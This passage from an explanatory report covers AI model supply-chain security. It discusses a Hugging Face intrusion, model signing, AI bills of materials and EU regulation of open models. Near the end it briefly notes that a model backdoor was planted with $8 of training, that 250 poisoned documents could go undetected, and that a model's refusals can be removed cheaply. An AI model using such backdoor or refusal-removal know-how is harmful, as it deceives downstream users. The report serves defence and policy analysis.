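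The company later found, among other things, no unauthorised changes to code and no unauthorised packages. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, calls these findings "bounded". They depend on which machines and logs the investigators examined, and they don't rule out that the intruder had permission to change files at some point.

Outsiders could check only part of this. Anyone who had downloaded a model before the attack could compare its checksums with those of the current files. Thousands of people have copies of a popular model, so somebody could have caught a silent change. If an obscure model's only copy was on the Hub, outsiders had no earlier copy to compare it with. They also couldn't inspect the internal logs. Hugging Face hired forensic specialists. OpenAI (2026) arranged for METR and Redwood Research to assess how its models had behaved, but that assessment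 was not an audit of the Hub's files.

A signature could have let the insurer check for itself whether the files came from the university group. If the group had signed its model with a key or account outside Hugging Face, a thief with Hugging Face's credentials could have replaced the files but not produced a matching signature. A checksum on the model's page offers less protection, because whoever can change the file may also be able to change the page. A signature that the Hub makes automatically on a publisher's behalf also offers less protection.

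Hugging Face also advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. Someone with a stolen token that permits uploads can publish a new version that looks like an ordinary update by the owner, and applications that aren't pinned to a specific version would download it.

### A bill of materials for the insurer's application

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. An AI bill of materials adds the models and datasets. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP. A simplified CycloneDX entry for the insurer's model might contain:

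| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| type | machine-learning-model |
| name | claims-summary |
| version | 4f1c9a… (the pinned state of the repository) |
| purl | pkg:huggingface/letterlab/claims-summary@4f1c9a… |
| hashes | SHA-256 of model.safetensors: 9b2e07… |
| licenses | Apache-2.0 |
| pedigree | The base model's name and version |
| datasets | 5,000 claims letters, not published |

The "purl" is a standard address that identifies where a component came from. The insurer's list would have similar entries for the summarising library, Transformers, the agent framework and LiteLLM, and record which components depend on which others.

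On the morning of the first LiteLLM attack, the insurer could have used this list to find which of its applications contained version 1.82.7 or 1.82.8, even though nobody there had chosen LiteLLM. The pedigree field would help if researchers discovered a fault in the base model. If Cursor had provided a list with that field filled in, customers of Composer 2 would have known on the first day that it was built on Kimi K2.5.

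An inventory can't reveal a fault that nobody has reported, and it usually leaves out copied code like SGLang's. Somebody also has to update it whenever a component changes.

### How complete such lists are

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, July 2026) tested what a tool could produce from the information already on the Hub. The study ran OWASP's generator on the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads that it could process. The generator writes a CycloneDX list and scores it out of 100 by how many of the expected fields it could fill.

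| Category | Maximum points | Average share of fields filled |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% |
| Basic description of the component | 20 | 81.75% |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% |
| External links | 10 | 68.02% |

Multiplying each category's points by its share gives:

20 + 8 + 16.35 + 5.85 + 6.80 = 57.0

The generator also deducts 5% when five or more important fields are missing, which brings the result close to the reported average of 54.31. No model scored above 68.7.

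Of the lists, 73.14% gave a licence, but only 39.35% named a dataset and only 16.74% mentioned technical limitations. Nearly all had something in the description field, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions (0.22%) were more than a placeholder.

Some of these gaps probably come from the generator rather than from publishers. No list contained an intended use, although Hugging Face tells publishers to describe it on the model card and many cards have a heading for it. At least a few publishers of the nearly 98,000 fairly popular models must have filled it in. The perfect score for required fields is also weak evidence of what publishers document, because it covers items such as the format's name and a serial number, which the generator can write on its own. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the generator extracts information may affect the results.

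The score is also a poor measure of security. The fields that Erfan and colleagues report include neither a checksum of the weights nor the name of the base model. A list could therefore score full marks without helping the insurer detect a replaced file or trace a flaw to the base model. Erfan and colleagues sensibly advise users to look at the individual fields instead of assuming that a list is complete because it exists.

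AIBoMGen is a tool that writes and signs a model's inventory while the model is training. It can record the datasets and software actually in use, so nobody has to reconstruct them later from a model card. But the publisher has to choose to run it, and it can't supply the history of a base model whose developer kept no such record.

### Who should do the checking

The argument for making hubs responsible is that one check there protects all their users. Hugging Face sees each upload, so it could review each new chat template and require signatures from popular accounts. But a hub can't judge whether a model suits a particular company, and strict blocking would remove many harmless files along with the few malicious ones. The July intrusion is also a reason not to rely on the hub alone.

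Publishers know things about their models that nobody else can find out, such as which data they used and what they changed. Signing a model takes a few minutes, but fully documenting the training data may take weeks, and a student who publishes a model from her thesis has no compliance department to do it for her. Signing with Sigstore can also put the signer's email address in a permanent public log, which many hobbyists would dislike. Publishers can sign with their own key instead, but then they have to keep it safe.

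Republishers have a strong claim to responsibility because they are the last to change the files. Most of them work for nothing, however, and some work in bulk. The account mradermacher owned about 1,592 of the repositories in Sokhansanj's study of uncensored models. If each one needed ten minutes of paperwork:

1,592 × 10 minutes ≈ 265 hours

That is more than six weeks of full-time work for one volunteer on one category of models. She might reasonably stop publishing, and her users would turn to somebody less careful. Conversion tools could eliminate almost all of this work by automatically recording the original model's checksum, the tool's version and the settings, and signing the result.

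Companies that build products on the models earn money from them and know what harm a failure would cause. An insurer that uses a model to summarize claims can test whether the summaries treat certain claimants unfairly, a test neither Hugging Face nor a volunteer would think to run. But the insurer can't see the training data, and if 500 companies use the same model, they may all pay for the same investigation.

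The work is best divided according to what each party can do with little effort. Publishers and republishers can sign files and record where they came from, if tools automate most of the work. Hubs can scan every file and display those records. The companies that profit from the product should do the expensive testing and share what they find.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

European law broadly takes this approach. *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the European Union. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, but the duty to report security problems began on 11 September 2026, as NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms.

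The reporting duty falls on manufacturers, meaning those who develop a product, or have it developed, and market it under their own name. They must report a vulnerability when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it. They must also report severe incidents, which can include the introduction of malicious code into a product, according to TechTarget. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on an exploited vulnerability is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available.

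A company that sells a claims program in the EU would therefore probably have to report if it discovered that the program had shipped with October's malicious version of LiteLLM. It would not have to report a suspicious template that had reached no product. The insurer may have no duty to report under this law if only its own employees use its application, because the law covers products supplied to others in the course of business.

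From December 2027 manufacturers must also draw up a software bill of materials that covers at least the top-level dependencies. For the insurer's application, that minimum would include the summarising library but not LiteLLM, which is two steps further down. Manufacturers that use other people's components, including free ones, must exercise due diligence in proportion to the risk. The Regulation suggests checking a component's history of security updates, searching vulnerability databases and running extra tests. A manufacturer that finds a flaw should tell the component's maintainer and, where appropriate, share its fix.

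The Regulation mostly exempts volunteers. It doesn't treat the supply of free and open-source software as commercial if its maker doesn't monetise it, and people who only contribute code to someone else's project have no duties. Accepting donations doesn't make the supply commercial, as long as they don't exceed the costs and the recipient isn't trying to make a profit. A hub doesn't put a program on the market just by hosting it.

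Foundations and companies that give sustained support to open-source projects intended for commercial use are a separate category called stewards. They must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report serious problems, but they can't be given administrative fines, according to the European Commission. Lawyers and advisers disagree about when the stewards' reporting duty starts. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 24 CRA* gives December 2027 as the start date for the whole article on stewards, while Sorena argues that the reporting part already applies because it refers to the rules that began in September 2026.

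It is also unclear how these exemptions apply to weights. The Regulation defines free and open-source software by its openly shared source code. That definition fits LiteLLM well, but the developer of an open-weight model may not have published any training code. In July 2026 the European Commission issued more than 80 pages of guidance on the law. The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day expects the authorities to rely on it (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

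### The AI Act and modified models

The EU's AI Act puts separate duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* uses 10²³ training operations as a rough threshold for such a model. Providers must document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

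Developers of open models don't have to provide the documentation or appoint a representative, but they still need a copyright policy and a training summary. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and publish its weights and information about its design and use. Charging for commercial use ends the exemption, according to PPC Land, so Mistral's Medium 3.5, whose licence has a revenue-based exception, probably doesn't qualify. The exemption also doesn't cover models that pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

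A training summary gives users more information than most open-weight developers have volunteered. But it won't help anyone find 250 poisoned documents, because it describes the sources in general terms and doesn't list every page.

Someone who modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training computation. The seven-billion-parameter model in the earlier calculation took 6.3 × 10²³ operations to train, so the threshold is 2.1 × 10²³. If the university group fine-tuned it three times over on 5,000 letters of 1,000 tokens each, by the same rule of thumb it used:

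6 × 7,000,000,000 × 15,000,000 = 6.3 × 10¹⁷ operations

That is a millionth of the computation used in the original training, and the threshold is about 330,000 times higher. If the group didn't know how much computation the original took, it could use a third of 10²³ as the threshold instead, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). It would still be far below that. Technology's Legal Edge (2025) notes that the Commission expects few modifications to qualify.

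Composer 2 might be one of them. By Cursor's own figures, its training used about three times as much computation as the Kimi base, or about nine times the threshold. Even a modifier that counts as a provider only has to document its own changes and new training data. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission still judges each case individually.

The threshold is a reasonable way to spare small developers paperwork, but computation is a poor guide to how dangerous a change is. ProjectDiscovery planted its backdoor with $8 of training, and removing a model's refusals can take even less. Both use far less than a third of the original computation, so anyone who makes such a change and publishes the result would normally not have to provide documentation under these rules.
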